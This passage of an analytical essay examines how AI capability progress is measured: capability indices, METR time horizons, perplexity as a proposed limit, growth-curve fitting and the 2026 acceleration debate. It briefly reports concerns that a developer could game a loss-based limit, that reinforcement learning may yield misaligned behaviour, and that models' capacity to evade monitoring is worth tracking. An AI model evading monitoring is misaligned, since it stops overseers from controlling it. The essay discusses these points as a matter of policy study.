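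AECI and ECI scores look alike, but they come from separate fits, each with its own zero and unit. Ho and colleagues therefore warn against comparing abilities across fits, even when the fits differ only in how much data they used. Shared anchor models would fix the scale at two points, but the spacing elsewhere would still depend on which benchmarks each index included and how testers ran the models.

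A few older models can be used to check how closely the two indices agree. On the AECI, GPT-4o scores 127 and o3 scores 149, a gap of 22 points. In the paper by Ho and colleagues, the same two models are 0.74 units apart, which converts to 18 ECI points if the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet anchors the scale at 130, and 22 if the October version does. The indices therefore roughly agree on these two models, but the choice of which version to use as the anchor can change the gap, and with it the apparent pace, by about a fifth. It would be risky to assume that the indices agree as well on the models of late 2026, many of which appear on only one of them.

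The AECI shares the ECI's bias towards work that a computer can mark. METR cautioned that it measures easily verified tasks and might overstate real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

METR also has a combined index, the MCI. Kinniment and colleagues describe its modelling method in an appendix to their November 2026 update, separately from their checks on the time horizon. The MCI has a different scale from the ECI and AECI. Converting MCI points into points on either of the other indices would require models with scores on both the MCI and that index, and the conversion rate might vary along the scale.

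### Whether the steps are equal

In August 2026 Gregory Lewis raised a more basic objection to all of these measures. To say that progress has become faster, you need an interval scale, on which a step of one unit means the same amount everywhere. Celsius is such a scale, because warming from 10 to 20 degrees is as large a change as warming from 20 to 30. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. If I get 6 out of 10 on a maths test and you get 4, I am probably better at maths, but it doesn't follow that I am 50% better.

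The ECI does produce units, but Lewis objects that they come from the S-curve, which Ho and colleagues chose for simplicity. Other curves can fit the data about as well and would space the models differently.

In the example with three models, the logistic curve made the first gain in ability twice the second. With the cumulative curve of the normal distribution, another standard S-shape, the first gain is 2.2 times the second. Lewis accepts that this particular problem is minor and that the chart's overall shape would hold despite it.

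His larger worry is that people design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, so the benchmarks change as the models do. From 2024, many new benchmarks tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. Lewis finds that benchmarks released since then have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones, or about twice as steep if he removes the penalty that keeps the fitted slopes small.

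The fit should correct for steepness, but it may not correct enough. If it had estimated the slope of the hard benchmark in the example as 1.5 instead of 2, the third model would have gained 1.33 units over the second instead of 1, and progress would have looked a third faster. Lewis thinks something like this could explain the ECI's faster rise since 2024.

Time horizons have real units, but Lewis doesn't think hours are equal steps of ability either. Claude Opus 4.6 had more than twice the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5. If ability were proportional to hours, the step between these two models, released within months of each other, would be larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the exponential growth in horizons may reflect more about people than about models, because the time a person needs rises steeply as a task gets harder. On that view,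 the logarithm of the horizon is a closer measure of ability than the horizon itself.

### What survives a change of scale

To make Lewis's objection precise, suppose a published index $A(t)$ preserves the order of models but may stretch or squeeze the distances between them. The true scale is then $g(A)$, where $g$ is an unknown, strictly increasing function. A conclusion is safe if it holds for every such $g$.

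Conclusions about the shape of growth are unreliable because they depend on the choice of scale. If the record score $A(t)$ always rises, one permissible choice of $g$ is the inverse of $A$, which gives $g(A(t)) = t$, a straight line. So any record of continuous improvement is steady on some scale and accelerates or slows down on others.

| Conclusion | Holds on every scale? |
|---|---|
| This model is better than that one | Yes |
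| One developer reached a given level six months after another | Yes, because rescaling doesn't move dates |
| One developer went from 130 to 140 in half the time another took | Yes, because both covered the same stretch |
| Progress was twice as fast in 2026 as in 2024 | No, because the two years cover different stretches |
| Growth is exponential rather than linear | No |
| The latest jump was the largest so far | No |

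The phase of progress is hard to identify because whether growth looks steady, accelerating or gradually slowing depends on the axis. A complete halt, with no new records, would show up on any axis. Whether AI is speeding up its own development depends less on the axis because it is a question about causes, but measuring the size of the effect still requires choosing one.

This damage also occurs in practice. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a quality index from 4,605 benchmark scores to measure how fast AI prices were falling at constant quality, and found that they fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. Zhu then excluded the benchmarks flagged for contamination, meaning that models may have seen the questions in training. The ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old order and the new, so the index would have looked robust to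 anyone who checked only the ranking. But the estimated rate of price change changed by 0.49 log points a year, two thirds of the original estimate.

A sudden change of pace is harder to attribute to the choice of scale than a gradual one. If $g$ is smooth, the slope on the new scale is $g'(A)$ times the slope on the old one. $A$ is practically the same just before and just after a break, so $g'(A)$ cancels out of the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one. A sharp doubling of pace therefore remains a sharp doubling on every smooth scale. A change of scale could create one only if it had a bend at exactly the score the best models had reached on that date.

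Plotting a separate line for each developer could show whether a bend comes from the scale or from a new training method, which a single line through the record scores cannot do. Developers reach the same score at different times. If the scale has a bend at, say, 130, each developer's line should bend as it passes 130, whenever that happens. If a new training method spread through the industry in a particular year, the lines should bend at about the same date but at different scores. Noisy scores and small numbers of models would make this test hard to run well.

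### Agreement between measures, and a rule of thumb

A common reply to Lewis is that different measures agree. Ho and colleagues compared their ability scores for models with METR's time horizons, which are based on how long tasks take people. They fitted a straight line on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. Ability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data. The ECI did not use METR's results as an input, so this agreement was not guaranteed.

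METR's task set also consists of smaller sets placed end to end, with very short software actions followed by longer tasks. Lewis argues in reply that the longer tasks separate models more sharply, as the newer benchmarks in the ECI do, and that the best models moved from the short tasks to the longer ones at about the time of the apparent speed-up. If so, the same distortion could affect both measures. However, Epoch AI finds a speed-up of only 40% in time horizons, six months after the larger one in the ECI. Finding a speed-up in both measures makes a fluke in either data set less likely, but it doesn't rule out a shared distortion.

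The link with time horizons is still useful, because it turns index points into something more concrete. The line that Ho and colleagues fitted is

$$\text{horizon in minutes} \approx e^{3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

The horizon doubles with each increase of $\ln 2 / 3.69$, or about 0.19, units of ability. GPT-5 scores 20 ECI points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and is 0.68 or 0.84 units higher in ability, again depending on the version of Sonnet. A doubling therefore corresponds to about 5 ECI points (between 4.5 and 5.5). Ho and colleagues used the 50% horizon, but the same rule works for the 80% horizon as long as the ratio between the two stays roughly constant.

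At 15 points a year and 5 points per doubling, the horizon doubles $15/5 = 3$ times a year, or once every 4 months. At 4.5 or 5.5 points per doubling, it doubles every 3.6 or 4.4 months. This fits the pace that Ho and colleagues measured at the frontier, 0.55 units a year, which their formula converts to a doubling every 4.1 months.

The conversion is rougher for individual models. It gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 1 hour 48 minutes for o3 and 3 hours for GPT-5, all reasonably close to METR's values. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it gives 37 minutes, but METR measured about an hour. You would expect the estimate to be too low for a model that is better at coding than its general score implies. The rule also comes from models with horizons of a few hours at most, so using it for agents that can do a week's work is an extrapolation.

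The rule also doesn't make the steps equal. It shows that ECI points and doublings of human time have moved together, but Nguyen and Fithian found that some doublings are much easier for AI than others. The rule does give a definite meaning to claims such as "Agents now double the length of task they can do every 4 months", so people can check them without agreeing on what capability is. I think that is enough for most practical purposes.

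### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure that needs no benchmark questions. Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pre-training, and only later apply reinforcement learning. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text that it hasn't seen. Its logarithm, the pre-training loss, is

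$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports values, measured on the company's own code, of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits based partly on this measure, and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models.

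Perplexity doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, but its scale is also hard to interpret. Some of any text is unpredictable, so the loss has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. Pachocki expects progress to look slower near the floor, even as smaller improvements bring larger leaps in intelligence. The curve could therefore flatten while abilities accelerate.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first, which matters most for measuring progress, is that loss leaves out everything models gain from reinforcement learning. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports the figures he used in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

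| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the AECI rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss than o3 but a clearly lower AECI score. Rescaling either measure can't reconcile them, because they rank GPT-4.5 and o3 in opposite orders.

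As 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports, Kaplan also objects that a developer under a limit could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a cap on pre-training alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. He would also track the abilities of finished models, their capacity to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) adds, from Anthropic's reply, that companies could use the time under a cap to find better training methods.

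Comparing companies is also difficult because each measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are therefore comparable. Even within OpenAI's series, a change in how the models split text into tokens may have distorted the results, according to Zvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Zvi also mentions Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, but doubts it himself.

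If the curve is right, OpenAI's pre-training hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. Time horizons grew greatly over those three years. Zvi concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from reasoning and other training after pre-training, with GPT-4.5, a larger model, as the exception. Loss is therefore a poor measure of the overall pace of progress, but comparing it with the ECI helps show which stage of training the gains came from.

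## Fitting growth curves and comparing them

Almost any smooth curve with a few adjustable numbers will closely fit two or three years of AI scores, so a close fit is weak evidence for a curve. A better test is whether a curve fitted only to earlier scores predicts the scores of later models. Epoch AI built its April 2026 study, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, around that test, and other analysts could use it on almost any measure.

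### Four metrics, four data sets, eight curves

Epoch AI used the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, then built two more indices from models' answers to individual questions. One combines several sets of competition and research-level mathematics problems. The other uses WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code with only five attempts and no outside tools.

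The choice of models to plot can create or hide an apparent change of pace, so Epoch AI prepared each metric's data in four ways.

| Preparation | Data points |
|---|---|
| Record-setters | Each model that beat every earlier release |
| Named releases | The main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants |
| Daily best | The best score available on each day |
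| Daily interpolated | The same, with a straight line drawn from each record to the next |

The daily interpolated version addresses a problem with the first two. If companies start releasing models twice as often, in smaller steps, the chart gets more points per year, and a fit that weights each point equally can show faster progress when only the release schedule has changed.

Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each data set. In the formulas, $y$ is the score and $t$ is the time in years since the first observation.

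| Curve | Formula |
|---|---|
| Straight line | $y = a + bt$ |
| Reasoning split | One straight line for reasoning models and a separate one for the rest |
| Line with at most one break | As the straight line, but the slope may change once |
| Log-augmented line | $y = a + t(b + c\ln t)$ |
| Quadratic | $y = a + bt + ct^2$ |
| Power law | $y = a + b(t + t_0)^p$, with $p > 1$ |
| Exponential | $y = a + be^{ct}$ |
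| Hyperbolic | $y = a + b/(t_0 - t)$ |

For METR's data, $y$ is already a logarithm, so the straight line represents exponential growth in hours. Epoch AI allowed the five smooth curves at the bottom to stay straight or bend upward, but not downward. The study can therefore distinguish steady progress from acceleration, but it was not designed to find a plateau.

The test is called expanding-window cross-validation. For the time horizon, Epoch AI fitted all eight curves to the models released by January 2024 and measured how badly each curve predicted the models of the following six months. It then added one observation at a time, refitting the curves and measuring the errors again, until the data ran out. Epoch AI then picked the curve with the lowest average error. The tests on the other metrics started later, in June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for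 WeirdML, because each curve needed at least four or five points.

Epoch AI chose the error at six months ahead as its main measure in advance, and also calculated errors for the next release and for 3, 9 and 12 months ahead. With five forecast distances and four data sets, an analyst who chose after seeing the errors could probably find a combination that favoured any of several curves.

Forecast errors are a better guide than the fit to past data because extra flexibility never worsens that fit. A quadratic with $c = 0$ is a straight line, so the best quadratic fits the data at least as well as the best line, even when the true trend is straight. In that case, the extra term only fits noise in the sample. Beyond the sample, it adds an error that grows with the square of time, so the quadratic forecasts worse than the line.

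Comparing a forecast with later results can also show that a simple curve no longer fits. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the best models' abilities up to the start of September 2024, and it slightly underestimated the best models' abilities over the following year. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

The samples are small, so one unusual model can determine which curve fits best. Epoch AI removed each observation in turn, or each successive tenth of the daily data, and checked whether the ranking changed. Any curve that fit better than the top-ranked one in at least 5% of these trials also counted as one of the best fits. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

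### Three metrics sped up and one did not

The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of faster progress than a single straight line from 2023 onward would allow. The reasoning split, which uses separate lines for reasoning models and other models, fit best across the three. The line for reasoning models started with a one-off jump in performance and was about two to three times as steep as the other line. The main conclusions held under all four ways of preparing the data.

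Taken at face value, this is faster growth after a one-off break. We can't tell from it what caused the break, because several things changed within a few months of each other. Developers used more reinforcement learning, models began to write out their reasoning, and users could apply much more computing power to each answer. The term "reasoning model" covers all three changes.

The reasoning split was also chosen with hindsight. Cross-validation protects against fitting the slopes to noise, but an analyst in January 2024 wouldn't have considered a reasoning split. The result shows that the split describes 2023 to early 2026 well. It is weaker evidence that anyone could spot the next break in time.

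On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on the benchmark's unusual format, which involves writing code in five attempts without tools. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably, so the result isn't firm evidence that progress stayed steady.

The other three metrics focus heavily on programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

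Several other accelerating curves also predicted each metric well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a growth rate. For example, suppose time horizons were doubling twice a year two years ago and are doubling four times a year now. Four of these curve shapes can match both rates exactly but give very different forecasts.

| Curve for the logarithm of the horizon | Growth in 6 months | In 1 year | In 2 years |
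|---|---|---|---|
| Two lines with one break | 4.0 times | 16 times | 256 times |
| Quadratic | 4.4 times | 23 times | about 1,000 times |
| Exponential | 4.5 times | 27 times | about 3,000 times |
| Hyperbolic | 4.7 times | 33 times | about 13,000 times |

After six months, the fastest curve is only 17% above the slowest. Measurement error for a single model is much larger than that, so a six-month forecast test can reject the steady trend but can hardly distinguish between the accelerating curves. A two-year test would separate them easily, but reasoning models had existed for only about 19 months when Epoch AI published.

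### Dating the break

Before this study, Epoch AI had looked for a break in the ECI without using information about which models could reason. It took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record. It then tried 5,000 possible break dates, fitting two straight lines that had to meet at each date, and chose the date with the smallest total squared error.

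| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pace before the break | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Pace after the break | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The time horizon doubles for about every 5 ECI points gained, so the two paces correspond to doubling times of about 7 and 4 months.

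Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared them using the AIC and BIC, two scores that penalize each extra parameter. Lower scores are better. The AIC fell from 48.8 for one line to 43.6 for two, and the BIC, which has the harsher penalty here, fell from 50.4 to 47.0. By the BIC, the evidence favours a break by a factor of about 6. When Epoch AI resampled the frontier data 2,000 times, two lines scored better than one in about 80% of the samples on the BIC and 90% on the AIC. This is good evidence for a break, though not overwhelming.

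The date is puzzling, because even the end of the interval, in August 2024, is before OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September. The fit may place the corner too early because it requires the two lines to meet. Suppose scores jumped by $J$ points in September and then rose faster. Two lines that meet can't show a jump, so the best fit starts the steeper line early, by about $J$ divided by the difference in slopes. That difference is 7.1 points a year, so a jump of 3 points would move the corner back by five months, from September to April. A jump of that size is plausible, because the full version of o1, released in December 2024, scored 10 points above the previous summer's best model, and the old pace would have added only about 5 in that time.

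However, some of the speed-up may really have come before reasoning models. The record rose by only 1.5 points in the 13 months after GPT-4, then by 5 between April and late May 2024, when Google released an updated Gemini 1.5 Pro. The corner in April may partly mark the end of a slow year.

Epoch AI found a smaller and later speed-up in METR's time horizon, of 40% in October 2024. The easy stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's tasks may be one reason the speed-up looks smaller, since it would have inflated growth before the break.

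### How soon a doubling of pace would show

It took well over a year of data to establish the 2024 break. Ho and colleagues tested whether their method could detect the next one sooner, using simulated data so that they knew the right answer. They simulated models whose abilities rose linearly and then suddenly sped up, while new benchmarks got harder at a constant rate. They then generated noisy benchmark scores from these abilities and difficulties. With their method, they used only the scores to estimate the abilities, find the most likely break and compare the slopes on either side. They counted an acceleration as detected if the later slope was steeper by more than a set factor.

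With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months. Larger accelerations were not much quicker to detect, but raising the noise from half to four times the baseline level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was also slower when only a quarter of the models sped up, as might happen if one company made a discovery and kept it secret.

The method's weakness is that it often raises false alarms. On synthetic data with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Even if it never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would multiply the odds of one by only $1/0.38$, or about 2.6, which would raise a prior probability of 20% to about 40%. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to look for other evidence.

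On the real data, their method also placed a break in April 2024, with a later slope 1.95 times the earlier one. That is just below the threshold of 2 they had set, so the method would not have flagged one of the best-documented accelerations in AI.

### The case for a plateau

In its March 2025 paper, METR fitted linear, hyperbolic and exponential curves, none of which levels off, to the time horizons of models from 2019 onward. The exponential fitted much better than the other two. The data ended only six months after the release of o1-preview, so METR could hardly have detected an acceleration caused by reasoning models.

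In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that METR dismissed S-shaped curves too quickly. METR had said that if you fit a sigmoid, or logistic curve, its inflection point is far in the future. The inflection point is where growth in hours starts to slow down. Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and got an inflection point of 6 June 2025, which had already passed.

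They also offer an explanation for why growth looked exponential until then. In their model, an AI system's time horizon is the product of two technologies:

$$h = \gamma_1 \cdot b(d) \cdot \big(1 + \gamma_2 \cdot r(d)\big)$$

Here $d$ is the release date, $b$ is the ability of the base model, and $r$ is the quality of its reasoning, which is zero for models that don't reason. Both $b$ and $r$ are sigmoids. On this account, base models improved quickly as developers made them larger and then began to level off, but the addition of reasoning kept the total rising. Ge and colleagues estimate that base models passed their inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then flattens unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

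They support this with a theorem about a simpler case, in which $k$ technologies multiply and pass their inflection points one after another at equal intervals. Early on, all $k$ grow exponentially, and their product grows at a rate of $k$. The rate falls by about one as each technology matures, and growth stops when the last one does.

The theorem is correct, but it is a poor match for the history of AI. On a logarithmic axis, a sigmoid never gets steeper, and neither does a product of sigmoids, because multiplying them adds their logarithms. A simple product therefore can't produce the acceleration of 2024. The model that Ge and colleagues fitted can produce it, because the "1 +" in the formula lets reasoning start from nothing and add to an existing horizon.

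The loss function, the measure of error that a fit minimises, has a large effect on the result. METR minimised squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two adds the same amount to the loss for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted their single sigmoid to the horizon in minutes. On that scale, giving GPT-4 a horizon of 1 minute instead of 5 adds almost nothing to the loss, while a 10% error for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 162 minutes, adds more than ten times as much. The fit therefore depends mostly on the last few models and very little on those from 2019 to 2023.

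The average error is 27 squared minutes for the single sigmoid, 204 for the two-technology model and 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, because they fitted the curves in different ways and their own curves have more parameters.

One of their results shows how unfair the comparison is. They also tried the two-technology model with exponentials in place of the sigmoids. That model is the same as METR's exponential when the reasoning term is zero, so its error could not have been larger than METR's if both fits had minimised this error. Its error was 2,875, more than eight times METR's. These errors mostly reflect how each curve was fitted and are of little use for deciding whether growth is exponential or sigmoid.

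### The plateau forecast against later models

A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The best horizons around 6 June 2025 were about 100 minutes, between those of o3 and Grok 4. The single sigmoid therefore implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes.

METR had already published a higher value seven weeks before the date on the preprint. On 19 December 2025, it gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Anthropic had released that model five days after the last one in the paper's data. The sigmoid's error averaged about 5 minutes on the models it was fitted to, but was at least an hour and a half on the next model to set a record. This one measurement wasn't conclusive, since the lower end of METR's interval for Opus 4.5 was 1 hour 49 minutes.

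Opus 4.6's result was harder to reconcile with the ceiling. METR published its estimate of about 12 hours on 20 February 2026, 11 days after the date on the preprint. Even the lower end of the interval that Lee reports, 5 hours, was above the ceiling. METR had switched to TH1.1 in the meantime, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, but raising the ceiling by the same percentage gives only a little over 5 hours. By November, the best models' horizons on METR's newer tasks were about a working week, roughly eight times the raised ceiling.

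The two-technology model needs a separate test because its plateau comes later. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and doubling every seven months, METR's old trend reaches a little under 5 hours in July 2026. In the model, reasoning is then at about half its maximum, so it can at most double the total. If base models have nearly levelled off by then, the plateau is below 10 hours, which is at most a quarter of a working week.

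METR's old trend, which doubled every seven months, was also too low. Ge and colleagues were right that it was a fragile basis for forecasts, but the data rose above it instead of falling below. According to Newsroom America, METR's November update still found exponential growth on tasks that a computer can check.

Ge and colleagues could reply that they predicted a plateau only in the absence of breakthroughs, and perhaps there was one in 2026. But they give no way to recognise a breakthrough except by its effect on the curve, so almost any result would be consistent with their forecast. They were more cautious than some of their readers, describing continued exponential growth as plausible and asking others to check the competing forecasts against new data. A version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

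Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists the paper first among forecasts that announced a plateau too early. United Nations demographers kept predicting that falling birth rates would soon level off, and energy forecasters did the same for the growth of solar power. According to the essay, every exponential must end, but there is no reason for it to end at the moment someone analyses it.

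For people who don't trust any model of what drives AI progress, the essay recommends defaulting to Lindy's law, which says a trend should last about as long again as it already has. Counting from 2019, that means another seven years, with a 22% chance of less than two. But the essay states the rule in terms of the time since the trend last changed, and Epoch AI finds a change in 2024. Counting from then, the expected remaining time in spring 2026 was only about two years. The rule also doesn't predict the direction of the next change, which could be another acceleration.

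Some forecasts of a slowdown are based on a cause rather than a fitted curve. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, written after METR's January 2026 update, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once spending on reinforcement learning became a sizable share of all spending on computing power and could no longer grow so much faster than the rest. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months in November still means growth of about ten times a year, so the slowdown hadn't arrived by then. Such forecasts are easier to check because people can look at the spending as well as the time horizons.

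### Why a ceiling stays hidden

One failed plateau forecast doesn't mean there is no ceiling. The early signs of a ceiling would be slight, as a little algebra shows.

A logistic curve is $A = K/(1 + ce^{-kt})$. While $A$ is tiny, it follows the exponential $E = (K/c)e^{kt}$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{A}{E} = \frac{ce^{-kt}}{1 + ce^{-kt}} = 1 - \frac{A}{K}$$

The logistic curve is therefore below its early exponential by exactly the fraction of the ceiling it has reached, so at 10% of the ceiling it is 10% below the exponential. The last column of the table assumes an early doubling time of four months.

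| Fraction of the ceiling reached | Gap below the exponential | Time since 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | – |
| 25% | 25% | 6 months |
| 50% | 50% | 13 months |
| 75% | 75% | 19 months |
| 90% | 90% | 25 months |

METR originally estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 137 minutes, with an interval of 67 to 271 minutes, about a factor of two in each direction. With that much error, a 10% gap between an exponential and a curve that levels off is too small to detect. The gap reaches a factor of two only when ability is at half its ceiling and can at most double again. Using several models would make the slowdown detectable earlier than using one, but it would still require detecting a shortfall of 10% or 20% against an exponential whose own slope is uncertain.

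Small changes in a measured horizon cause large changes in the ceiling calculated from the formula. Suppose the exponential predicts a horizon of 100 minutes for the next model. If METR measures 90 minutes, the implied ceiling is $90/0.10$, or 15 hours. At 95 minutes it is about 32 hours, and at 99 minutes it is 165 hours. At 101 minutes there is no ceiling. METR can't measure horizons to within 10%, so a ceiling estimated from the early part of the curve is mostly noise.

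### A checklist for growth curves

Four errors account for much of the disagreement between published curves, and readers can check for each of them.

1. The start date may decide the answer. GPT-4 was a large step up and the year after it was slow, so a chart of the ECI that begins with GPT-4 in March 2023 shows a pace of about 1.4 points a year until April 2024. Beginning with GPT-3.5 a year earlier raises that to 4.2. From April 2024 to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 the pace was about 17 points a year, so the same speed-up looks twelvefold or fourfold when measured between endpoints. Epoch AI's fitted lines, which start in December 2021, put it at less than twofold. An analyst should repeat the fit from several start dates and report all the results.

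2. Plotting only record-setters favours lucky measurements. If four equally good models are each measured with a typical error of 2 ECI points, the best score will be about 2 points too high on average. With sixteen such models it will be about 3.5 points too high. A growing number of competitors can therefore raise the record by 1.5 points, or about five weeks of progress at the recent pace, without any model getting better. Fitting a list of models chosen in advance, such as each company's main releases, avoids most of this.

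3. A small error on the data used for the fit is no evidence of a good forecast. The analyst should hold back the most recent models, or publish dated predictions for the next few and score them later. If neither is possible, the curve is only a description of the past.

4. A curve can have more parameters than the data can support. The two-technology model has six for 15 models, only about half of which are reasoning models. Its inflection point for reasoning is six months after the last model in the data, so that date comes largely from the assumption that reasoning follows a sigmoid. Penalties such as the BIC help when choosing between curves, but they can't supply data from a part of the curve that no model has reached.

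## Deciding whether progress sped up again in 2026

Two Anthropic models prompted debate in early 2026 about whether progress had sped up again. Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, doubled the record 50% time horizon to about 12 hours. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and METR estimated its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. On the AECI, Mythos appeared to represent six months of progress in two months.

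METR's measurements couldn't settle the argument, because they were compatible with both no new speed-up and a large one. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of 3 hours 34 minutes on the same set of tasks. If the horizon had kept doubling every 131 days from there, the pace METR had measured since 2023, it would have reached about 13 hours by 7 April, well inside the interval for Mythos. The slower trend since 2019 gives 8.4 hours, just below the interval, so the result counted against that pace. The upper end of the interval, 55 hours, would be about nine months ahead of the faster trend.

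Anthropic's index had a different problem: very few models came after any possible break. In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried two break dates. The pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (a factor of 1.9) with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 (a factor of 4.3) with the break one model later, at Opus 4.6.

### Todd's check of other indicators

In spring 2026 Todd looked for signs of an acceleration in benchmarks, revenue, researchers' productivity and the price of computing power.

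The AECI showed a jump with Mythos, but an outside estimate put the model at about 161 on the ECI, close to the industry's trend. Todd guessed that the two differed because the AECI contained more agentic coding. A reader replied that the outside estimate was only Anthropic's AECI score converted to the ECI scale. If so, the two charts used the same result for Mythos but compared it with different models. Mythos was far ahead of Anthropic's earlier models but close to the trend for the best models from any company.

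Todd's favourite indicator is revenue, because companies can't easily game it and customers are unlikely to keep paying for agents that don't help them. The leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and in early 2026 it was growing at an annualised rate of 8-fold. These figures exclude Google because its Gemini revenue is hard to separate from the rest.

Anthropic's growing share of the total could account for much of that rise. If two companies start the year with equal revenue, and one grows 10 times while the other grows 3.5 times, their combined revenue grows 6.75 times. But Anthropic did speed up. Its revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, an annualised rate of 81 times. Todd doubted that this could last, because there wasn't enough computing power to serve so many new customers. He proposed watching total growth once Anthropic had most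 of the revenue. It would stay near 10 times a year if the field had accelerated, and drop towards OpenAI's rate if Anthropic had mainly been taking market share.

Revenue is also a late and indirect measure of ability. Customers may spend more because they have found new uses for models they already had, or less because competition has cut prices.

In February, Anthropic's researchers gave a median estimate that Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive. For Mythos, the average estimate was four times. Todd didn't trust the absolute numbers, since METR had found that software engineers greatly overestimate how much AI speeds them up. He preferred an estimate of 1.6 times from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Because research also needs computing power, Todd reckoned that this would speed up overall progress by only about 1.2 times, far less than the threefold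 speed-up needed to make six months of progress in two. Mythos was also built with help from earlier models, so its own usefulness can't explain its development.

Later evidence suggests a larger effect on productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. He based this on Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. His estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

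The price of computing power had been falling by about 30% a year, but it rose 30% in the four months before Todd wrote, leaving it nearly 50% above the old trend. Todd expects prices to rise if better models make each chip more valuable. An ordinary shortage would also raise them, so this was the weakest of his indicators of the pace of progress.

Todd concluded that Anthropic might be starting an acceleration but that it was too early to tell. He wanted to see more results, including Mythos's 80% time horizon, which he expected to be around 6 hours. METR measured it at about 4 hours, less than Todd expected. But Opus 4.6's was only 1 hour 10 minutes, and two months of progress at the pace since 2023 would have raised that to about 1 hour 40 minutes, so Mythos looks like a jump over Opus 4.6 at 80% reliability. Todd also wanted to know whether the next big releases would be above the ECI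 trend.

### What the next releases showed

Scores from later models can show whether the high points were noise, a one-off jump or the start of a new slope. If they were noise, later scores should scatter around the old line. After a one-off jump, later scores should stay above that line by a roughly constant amount. With a new slope, the gap should keep growing, by more than a point a month if the pace has doubled from 14 ECI points a year to 28.

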